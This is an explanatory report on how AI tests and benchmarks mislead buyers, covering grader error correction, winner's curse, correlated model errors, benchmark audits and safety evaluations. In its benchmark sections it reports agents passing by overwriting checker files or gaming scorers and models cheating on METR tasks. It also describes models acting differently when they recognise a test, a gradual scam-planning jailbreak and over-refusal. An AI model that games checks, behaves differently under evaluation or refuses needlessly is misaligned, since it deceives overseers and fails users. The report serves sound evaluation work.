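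A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures over a million decisions. The clean test can't rule out that many failures, though it doesn't make them likely. To bring the upper limit down to ten failures per million decisions, the testers would need 300,000 tests with no failures.

The agent caught all 11 malicious emails in Microsoft's phishing trial. The rule is too rough for a sample that small, but the agent's miss rate could be as high as 24% under the exact calculation.

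The rule applies only if the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of cases as the real decisions. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks are closer to ten independent tests than to 300, and ten tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%. The rule also does not cover an attacker who searches for the one input that fails. Testing only harmless cases provides no evidence about missed attacks, however many cases are included.

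The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes how one author's newborn daughter tested positive for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The laboratory had screened 13,000 babies before her without a positive result. Her chance of having the disorder was 100% if the test never gave false positives, but only 1.7% if it gave three in 13,000, the upper limit under the rule of three.

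Smith and colleagues narrowed this range with a Bayesian calculation, which combines the results with what people knew beforehand. From their understanding of the test, they had expected about one false positive per 1,000 healthy babies. The 13,000 clean results lowered this estimate to one in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. The estimate depends on the starting assumption, and two others they tried gave false positive rates of one in 2,300 and one in 30,000. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

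*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. In Casey's case, assuming the worst about the test lowers the estimated chance that she is ill from 5.3% to 1.7%, which might lead a doctor to skip the follow-up. A security manager who assumes the highest possible false alarm rate could dismiss a real attack for the same reason.

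### Automated graders

Marking thousands of written answers by hand is expensive, so testers often let a language model do it. The grader then makes its own false alerts and misses. If it looks for failures, the rate it reports is:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in this way for AI graders:

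true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of a customer service agent's cases as failures. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%. In 10,000 cases, the agent fails about 260 times. The grader catches 208 of these failures and wrongly flags 292 good answers, for a total of 500 flags. A company that allows at most 3% failures would wrongly reject the agent if it relied on the uncorrected rate.

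A grader can also make a product look better than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The grader in this example overstates failure rates below about 13% and understates those above, so good and bad products look more alike than they are. It would report 26.1% for an agent that fails 30% of the time.

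The correction requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which testers estimate by having people mark a sample of the same answers. This sample is often too small. Suppose it contains 100 failures and 100 good answers, and the grader marks 80 of the failures and 97 of the good answers correctly. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to about 6% for the true failure rate, even if the reported 5% comes from a huge number of graded answers. The best estimate is still about half the reported figure, but the company can't be sure that the agent meets its 3% limit.

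With even fewer human labels, the correction can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader's specificity on one set of films was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction is also useless if the grader misses every defect. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader checking AI agents that handled customers' transactions reported no defects in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity.

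The formula requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. For a grader that flips a coin, the sum is exactly 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that results become unstable when the sum is only slightly above 1.

The grader must also be as accurate on the test answers as on the answers that people marked, which is hard to guarantee. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 97%). The researchers then had to assume that these rates, from 164 pairs, held for all 65,704 pairs they wanted to classify.

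### Choosing the best of several vendors

Suppose ten vendors sell equally good systems, and a buyer tests each one on a separate sample of cases. Each score has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of 3 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the systems' true quality, so the winner's score overstates its quality by about 4.6 points. Each test is unbiased on its own, but the buyer introduces a bias by picking the highest score and treating it as the winner's true quality.

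Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for decisions in general. They recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which lowers the winning estimate towards what the buyer would have expected beforehand. The effect is smaller when there are real differences between the options, and this still held after they corrected their simulation results in 2007.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's score overstates its quality, including when the options are unequal. If the tests share no bias, the expected overstatement is (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is 1.54 for ten candidates. When the vendors are equal, h² is zero and the overstatement is again 4.6 points. If their true quality varies with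 a standard deviation of 3 points, as large as the test error, h² is one half and σ is 4.2. The winner's score is then about 3.3 points too high, but the winner is also about 3.3 points better than the average vendor, so the tests still help the buyer choose. The formula assumes that scores and errors are roughly normal and that the errors are independent of each other.

This effect alone could cause a bank to lose money, as in the payment example. Suppose ten fraud systems all have a true specificity of 97%, and the bank tests each on a different set of 200 genuine payments. The highest measured specificity will be about 98.7% on average, which is above the 98.1% needed to make money. The bank can avoid the mistake by testing the top-scoring system again on new payments.

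Published rankings of AI models have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were overstated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The largest overstatement was on a part of a benchmark with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the tasks and ranked the systems again. They estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high and that the evidence could not clearly separate the top 13 systems. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

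An overstatement of 0.9 points is much smaller than the 4.6 in the invented example, partly because all the systems answered the same 500 tasks. A hard set of tasks lowers every system's score, whereas with separate samples one vendor may get easy cases and another hard ones. Buyers should therefore test all candidates on the same cases. Using more cases also reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many. The estimates from Xu and colleagues cover only luck in the choice of tasks, so contamination or a vendor that publishes only its best results would add to the error.

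### A second model as a check

A company may hope that a second AI system will catch the first one's mistakes. In the payment example, the bank could block a payment only if both systems flag it as fraudulent. Suppose the second system also has 99% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If its errors were independent of the first system's, it would clear all but about 900 of the 29,970 legitimate payments that the first system flagged, and still confirm 980 frauds. Ignoring the cost of the second check, the bank's loss of $558,000 would become a gain of about $886,000.

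But the two systems may have learned from similar data and may wrongly flag the same payments. If the checking system repeats half of the false alerts, 14,985 remain and the gain is about $182,000. The check is still worth having, but the bank would have overestimated the gain by about $700,000. The checking system needs to clear about 38% of the false alerts to break even.

Language models' errors coincide more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032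 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than others. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers took company and size into account.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same case. A company might send a case to staff whenever two models disagree. If both models are wrong on questions like those on Helm, they will disagree, and so reveal the error, about 40% of the time, compared with 67% if their errors were random. On a yes/no decision such as blocking a payment, two wrong models always agree, so the company needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case.

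*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) offers some evidence that models fail on the same questions. All 37 models it compared got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If their errors had been independent, there would have been practically no such questions. Some of the 160 may be very hard or have a wrong answer key, and the models are now old. Still, a company that added a second or third of these models would have gained nothing on those questions.

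Taking the majority answer from many models can also disappoint. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows for certain which model is best before seeing the answers. But 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote if their errors were independent. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a user without the answer key couldn't tell which one.

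Shared errors affect automated grading as well. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark the same answer as correct when another model gives it. The grader correction then fails unless testers measure the judge's accuracy separately for each model. Giving the judge reliable information to check answers against may reduce this problem. The film and product grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked answers against catalogue entries, and it was no more lenient towards its own vendor's model than towards the others.

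Correlated errors can also lead several companies to wrongly reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so 20% is not the rate of wrongful exclusion. Lenders that use similar models could produce the same pattern, and an applicant whom one lender wrongly refused would gain little by trying another.

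A company shouldn't respond by choosing a poor model just because it is different. In the same study, employers got the best applicants when they used the newest models, which were more accurate but also more alike. A company can judge a second check by how many of the first system's errors it corrects on the company's own cases.

### When a test error does no harm

A wrong test result does no harm if the right one would have led to the same decision. Had specificity in the payment example been 98.5%, the bank would have earned about $191,000 instead of the expected $441,000. Its budget would have been wrong, but it would still have been right to buy the system. If ten vendors are equally good and a buyer picks the one that scored highest by luck, the buyer still gets a system as good as the others. The inflated score matters only if the buyer pays extra for it, or would have bought nothing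 at the true score. Smith and colleagues note that follow-up tests might have been the right step for Casey at any probability between 1.7% and 100%.

Choosing a cheaper response can make a decision less sensitive to test errors. Suppose the bank sends a text message, which costs $1 in staff time and annoyance, instead of blocking the payment at a cost of $50. The break-even precision falls from 5% to about 0.1%, so the system saves money whether its precision is 9.0% or 3.2%. This holds only if the message stops as many frauds as a block would, but some fraudsters persuade their victims to confirm the payment. Cyber defence involves a similar compromise, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

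Monitoring can also limit the harm if it catches the error early and the company can undo what it did. The bank should expect about 110 alerts per 10,000 payments based on the vendor's test, but it will get about 310. Someone counting the alerts would notice the difference within the first 10,000 payments, even without knowing which alerts are false. The loss at that point would be about $5,600, and staff could unblock the accounts.

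Counting alerts would not reveal a fall in sensitivity. If the system caught only 80% of frauds instead of 99%, the number of alerts per 10,000 payments would drop from about 110 to 108, which looks like ordinary variation. The bank would find out when customers reported missing money, and by then it might be unable to recover the payments.

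## Audits of the tests themselves

In the payment example, the vendor's score was at least correct for the payments in its own test. Researchers and AI companies who audited published benchmarks found many scores that were wrong even on the benchmark's own test, because the scoring program accepts bad answers or rejects good ones. They also found benchmarks whose designers never decided what the score should measure. Almost all of these audits cover language models and agents, so they have little bearing on classical predictive models such as Visa's card scoring.

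### Contested definitions and missing statistics

*Measuring what Matters*, a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed 445 articles that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked those by hand to select the final 445. For each article, one expert answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers concluded.

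Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Without these, a buyer can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

Many benchmarks also lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. About 22% of the benchmarks therefore had no definition, 37% had a contested one and 41% had one that most researchers would accept. Bean, Hafner and colleagues later wrote in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for the general public, that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition. That description doesn't distinguish missing definitions from contested ones, which were more common.

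The review gives harmlessness as an example of a contested term. Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that he can't keep up with his loan and asks what will happen if he stops paying. One test designer might treat a frank answer as harmful because it could encourage him to default, while another might treat a refusal as harmful because he needs the information. The same chatbot would pass one "harmlessness" test and fail the other, and a bank that saw only the score would not know which definition the test used.

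Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from data that was easy to get. The review illustrates the risk with the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on the exam therefore doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. A lender that wants a model to calculate repayments on a loan of £187,450 needs to test it on amounts like that.

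The percentages are less exact than they look. Two experts read 46 of the articles, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no question, that would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable than the one for contested definitions, because checking whether a paper contains a statistical test takes less judgement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may include many of those used in sales material.

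### Scoring the risk of relying on a benchmark

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, looked at benchmarks from the point of view of someone who has to make a decision. In the documentation of 26 benchmarks they identified 57 failure modes, or ways in which a benchmark could give its user faulty information, and 196 mitigations that make these failures less likely or less serious. They turned the list into a scoring system called BenchRisk, which works as follows:

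1. Experts give each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1.
2. Each failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case.
3. Each mitigation that the benchmark has adopted reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a set proportion.
4. The risk is severity times likelihood, and the benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in risk.
5. The points add up to separate scores for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

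In one failure mode, developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and adjust a model until its score improves. The severity is 0.8 and the initial likelihood is 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts on-demand testing. The experts estimated that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points for the reduction. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and gets no points for this failure mode. If AILuminate adopted a second measure that halved the remaining likelihood, it would get only another 0.12 points, because each mitigation reduces only the risk that remains after the earlier ones.

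All 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one of the five areas. The 0.8 severity and the 70% are expert judgements, and nobody measured how often unlimited testing misleads a buyer. With a severity of 0.5, AILuminate would have earned 0.35 points.

Five of the researchers checked their consistency by separately scoring BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, with a yes or no for each of the 196 mitigations. All five agreed on 117, four agreed on another 33, and they split three to two on the remaining 46, almost a quarter of the total. The overall kappa was 0.53, which indicates moderate agreement. The exercise tested only whether the five agreed about what BBQ had done, so it doesn't show whether other experts would choose the same severities.

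Adding up points can also mislead, because a benchmark with several minor mitigations can outscore one whose worst fault has been fixed. A buyer may get more use from the list of failure modes than from the totals. For example, a compliance officer can ask a vendor whether its developers could practise on the test or had the answers, without relying on anyone's estimate of severity.

### Agents that pass without doing the work

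Scoring an agent is harder than marking a multiple-choice exam, because the result may be a changed booking, a repaired program or a break-in. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound test in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent should be able to complete the task only if it has the ability being tested, and the scoring program should pass the agent only if it completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second. All ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

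One of the ten, τ-bench, simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the scoring program checks that the booking records are unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the records unchanged and passes. It would score 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. An airline that relied on this score could choose an agent that doesn't respond to customers. The risk is lower for a shop, since only 6% of the retail tasks had this fault. Buyers can protect themselves by asking what an agent that does nothing would score on the same test.

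The faults that Zhu and colleagues measured in other benchmarks pushed scores in both directions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the files that check their work | A perfect score is possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | The checks vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
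| WebArena | Using websites | The grader accepts irrelevant or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Using a web browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

Zhu and colleagues studied CVE-Bench in more detail. It tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in real web applications, and it had two scoring faults. One of its attacks is time-based SQL injection, in which the attacker tells a website's database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the answer from the delay. The scoring program only looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent has to make the web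 application contact a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Their success rate fell by 10% when Zhu and colleagues prevented this.

Subtracting 32.5 points from every published CVE-Bench score would be wrong. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best original results, from March 2025, as 10% when the agent received no description of the flaw and 12.5% when it did, so the overstatement must come from a different set-up. Version 2.0 of the benchmark included the repairs. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0, using 34 of the 40 tasks and giving no description of the flaws. The old scoring faults, the omitted tasks and a better harness may each have contributed to the rise from 10% to 90%, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

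An inflated score is most dangerous for a company that buys an agent to test the security of its own website, because the agent may miss weaknesses it appeared able to find.

### Broken tasks and leaked answers

Luck inflated the leaders' score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, by an estimated 0.9 points, but the benchmark also has larger problems. Each task is a real request to fix or extend an open-source program, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing those with obvious faults.

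OpenAI re-examined the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that was missing from the task description. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

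The Decoder reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but it is a share of the 138 audited tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, though the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more faults. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a model could improve considerably at programming without a matching rise in its score.

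Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and found that all three could reproduce some task descriptions or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, along with the software version that introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score had risen in the previous six months. Leaked answers could therefore produce a gain that large, though OpenAI didn't show that GPT-5.2 had solved all 31 from memory.

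OpenAI's reviewers concentrated on tasks that models failed, so they were likely to find tests that reject good solutions but probably missed tests that accept bad ones. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct solution.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result. As The Decoder points out, a contaminated benchmark can make competitors' models look better than they are, so a company may gain by discrediting it. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and the benchmark is public, so anyone can check the faulty tests. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and found that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

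Experts can make such errors even when they work carefully. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems published by the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from its original 50 problems to 43. Outsiders found or confirmed many benchmark faults only because they could inspect the tasks. A bank wouldn't use FrontierMath to choose a fraud system, and it often can't inspect a vendor's private test.

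### One scoring choice, three results

Even if every task is sound, testers have to decide what to do when an agent cheats, for example by altering the scoring program or looking up the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

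In 40-hour working weeks, the estimates range from less than two days to almost seven weeks. If a regulator wanted stricter safeguards for any model that could do a week's work by itself, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold on the lowest estimate and above it on the other two. METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which is another reason to doubt the two higher estimates.

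How a cheated task should be scored depends on what the reader wants to know, so a tester who publishes only one figure makes that choice for every reader. A company that plans to give the model work should count the task as a failure, because it would have received no usable work. For someone assessing what criminals could do with the model, counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly.

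### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if its input looks like a test, for instance because the request seems artificial or the company in the scenario has no customers or history. This is mainly a problem for safety evaluations, where the tester wants to know how the model will behave when nobody is checking. A classical fraud score does not have this problem, because it applies the same calculation to a payment whether or not it is part of a test.

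Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, review experiments in which models behaved differently under different kinds of supervision. They conclude that a model that complies under one set of tools, incentives and monitoring may not comply under another. They add that this doesn't make deployed models inherently deceptive, and that many of the experiments put models under artificial pressure.

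A test can greatly understate an agent's failure rate if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent discloses confidential data in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, the testers will observe a rate of 0.2%. Adding more cases of the same kind will only measure the wrong rate more precisely. If the testers run 300 cases and see no failures, only about 30 of those cases are informative, so the true failure rate could be almost 10%, rather than the at most about 1% that 300 clean cases would normally suggest.

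Nobody knows the real percentage for a given product, and a model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour. A company deploying an agent can reduce the problem by testing the agent on past cases from the company's own files, inside the system where it will work. These cases give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario does.

### Safety tests with a single prompt

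Many safety evaluations send the model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains why this isn't enough. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than the previous one, it means the model did better on a particular set of evaluations. The company had already written in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many evaluations were poor indicators of capability or safety.

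People can approach a harmful request gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user planning a romance scam, in which a fraudster feigns love to get money. The user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. A bank whose customers lose money this way would learn little from a test that asked the model once, openly, to write a scam. Kasneci and Kasneci add that attackers can use a refusal as a hint about how to rephrase the next question.

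Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if any of its replies in the conversation is inappropriate. This rule is sensible, but it makes a model more likely to fail in longer conversations. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model will fail 1% of single-prompt tests and about 18% of conversations with 20 replies. A buyer comparing two vendors' failure rates therefore needs to know how long each vendor's test conversations were.

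Refusal is also a poor measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, even though a person in crisis needs sympathy and directions to human help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. This also matters to security teams, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks can't explain how to defend against them.

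AI graders add errors of their own. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that they may favour longer answers or mark a harmful answer as safe because it contains a warning. Anthropic bases its advice on experience with its own models, which it sells, and it would benefit if customers considered competitors' simpler tests inadequate. The arithmetic of long conversations and the suicide example do not depend on Anthropic's credibility.

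### What flawed benchmarks are still good for

Researchers built many benchmarks to compare training methods, not to help a bank choose a supplier. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this and don't think every benchmark should adopt their mitigations. For example, publishing all the questions helps researchers find out why a model fails, but it also lets the questions leak into training data, which makes the benchmark worse for purchasing decisions.

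This defence doesn't cover benchmarks that companies print in their sales material or benchmarks designed for buyers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a safety index meant to help decision-makers choose models. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks. It covers harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer, as Anthropic recommends. But it still mostly measures refusals, and in Anthropic's suicide example neither a refusal nor an ordinary answer is right.

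Another defence is that a benchmark with wrong scores can still rank models correctly, which is true if its faults affect every system equally. Suppose system A solves 400 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, system B solves 380, and both fail all 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be faulty. Their scores are 80% and 76%. Without the faulty tasks, they would score 95.7% and 90.9%, with A still ahead. But if B had memorised the answers to 31 of the faulty tasks, it would score 82.2% and overtake A without being any better at programming. According to research that Zhu and colleagues cite, inadequate tests had put 24% of the top 50 places on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in the wrong order, so most places were right.

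How designers choose questions can also distort a ranking. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, describe two models that each solve half of all tasks. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will look far better. They criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer.

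Agreement between several benchmarks is better evidence of a model's ability than a score on one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two requirements from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and their pattern should differ from that of scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A model that leads on four separately written mathematics benchmarks is probably good at mathematics, even if each has some bad questions. The argument is weaker if all four took questions from the same textbooks and websites, since one leak could then raise every score.

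Benchmarks also wear out, so a bad test today may have been a good one at first. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this in a formula for how well a question separates strong models from weaker ones:

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because a question that every model answers, or that none does, can't show which models are better. As models improve, c rises above the difficulty of the easier questions, while z rises with exposure. Esposito and Zhang did not fit this theoretical model to test results, but it matches the history of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new.

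Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough to buy. In the payment example, the ten equally good fraud systems would all have lost the bank money.

### Whether anyone decided wrongly

None of these audits identifies a company or authority that made a wrong decision because of a faulty benchmark. The auditors examined tasks, scoring programs and documentation. To connect a fault to a decision, they would also need buyers' records showing which score the buyer saw, what other evidence it had, and what it would have done with a correct score. McGregor and colleagues cite research in which practitioners were reluctant to rely on benchmarks for real decisions. If that is typical, many faulty scores may have done no harm because buyers gave them little weight.

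Evaluations are most closely linked to decisions inside the AI companies. Anthropic says that safety evaluations help it decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs, and OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its framework for dangerous capabilities. A wrong score on these tests could affect every customer of the model. But in their accounts, neither company names a release it would have stopped or a safeguard it would have added had it known of the fault in time.

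## Controlled tests of AI in cyber defence

After an audit finds a fault in a test, it takes an experiment to show how much the fault matters. Security researchers have run the same AI systems on a flawed test and a stricter one, and the scores were often much lower on the stricter one. They have also let AI systems search real programs for planted flaws and attack a simulated company network.

### History: detectors that learned the wrong thing

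Many of the mistakes in this field are older than today's language models. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the cases a detector would meet in use. In 73%, the system had learned from information it wouldn't have in practice, such as data from the future. The 49 researchers from these papers who answered a survey all agreed that their own work might contain at least one of the mistakes.

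Arp and colleagues then measured the effect of some of these mistakes. They trained DREBIN, a detector of malicious phone apps, on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when both kinds came from Google's store. In the first test, the address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed that it missed four times as many malicious apps.

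Researchers can rarely get reliable labels for real network traffic, so they often test intrusion detectors on attacks staged in a laboratory. In one recording of a staged attack, malicious software called Mirai spreads through a network of three computers and nine connected devices. All harmless traffic seems to stop when the attack begins, which may be a fault in the recording. Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. A simple rule that only counted data packets caught 99.6%. The test therefore can't establish whether Kitsune detects anything more than a change in traffic volume, and counting packets wouldn't help against an attacker who works slowly.

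Labels are also poor in the code collections that researchers use to train and test flaw detectors. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined samples of 50 functions (small units of a program) that were marked as vulnerable in such collections. Only 24% of the sample from CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection, contained a flaw. An earlier study had found 25% for another collection, BigVul. In both collections, every function that a programmer had changed while fixing a flaw was marked as vulnerable, although programmers often change other code at the same time. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set also appeared in the training set.

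Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection called PrimeVul. They labelled functions more strictly, removed duplicates, and kept the newest code for the test. They reported the results partly as F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

A detector with 50% precision and 90% sensitivity has the same F1 score, 64%, as one with 90% precision and 50% sensitivity. Half of the first detector's alerts are false alarms that staff investigate for nothing, while the second detector misses half the flaws.

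After training on BigVul, StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul's test set but 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Flagging every function in PrimeVul's test set would have scored 5.2%. Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in that set had flaws, so calling every function safe would have been 97.3% accurate, slightly more than the model's 97.09%.

Wrong labels in the test explain only part of the fall. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead, its score rose to 18.05%, so better training data recovered about 15 of the 65 lost points. Flaws are also rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers any detector's precision and therefore its F1 score. The retrained model would still have been of little use to a security team. With false alerts limited to 0.5% of the harmless functions, it missed about 90% of the flaws. On this test set, staff would have received up to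 126 false alerts along with 72 real ones.

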